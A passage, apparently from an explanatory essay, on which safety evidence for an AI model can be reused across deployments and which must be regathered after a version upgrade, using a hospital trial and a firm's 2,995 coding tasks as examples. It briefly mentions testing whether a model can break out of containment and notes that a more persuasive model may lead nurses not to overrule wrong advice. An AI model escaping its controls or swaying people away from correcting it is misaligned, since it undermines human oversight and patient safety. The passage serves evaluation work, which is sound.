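| The agent completed 2,995 coding tasks safely | No | The tasks included no patients |

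The evidence that carries over from one use to another is mostly about the model or its developer, and it can be gathered once for all customers. It would save the hospital and the firm some work, but each would still need the evidence that decides its claim, which comes from the hospital's nurses or the firm's code.

Suppose the developer replaces version 5.0 with 5.1 and reports higher scores on every benchmark. Both claims would still need new evidence. The firm can rerun its 2,995 tasks automatically, perhaps overnight, and repeat the attempts to break out, since a more capable model may find a way that the old one missed. The hospital can test the new model on the patient records from its trial, which would quickly reveal a serious decline. But it can't learn from old records how nurses will respond to the new model's advice. If 5.1 explains its suggestions more persuasively, nurses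 may be less likely to overrule it when it is wrong. To find out, the hospital would have to repeat at least part of the trial.
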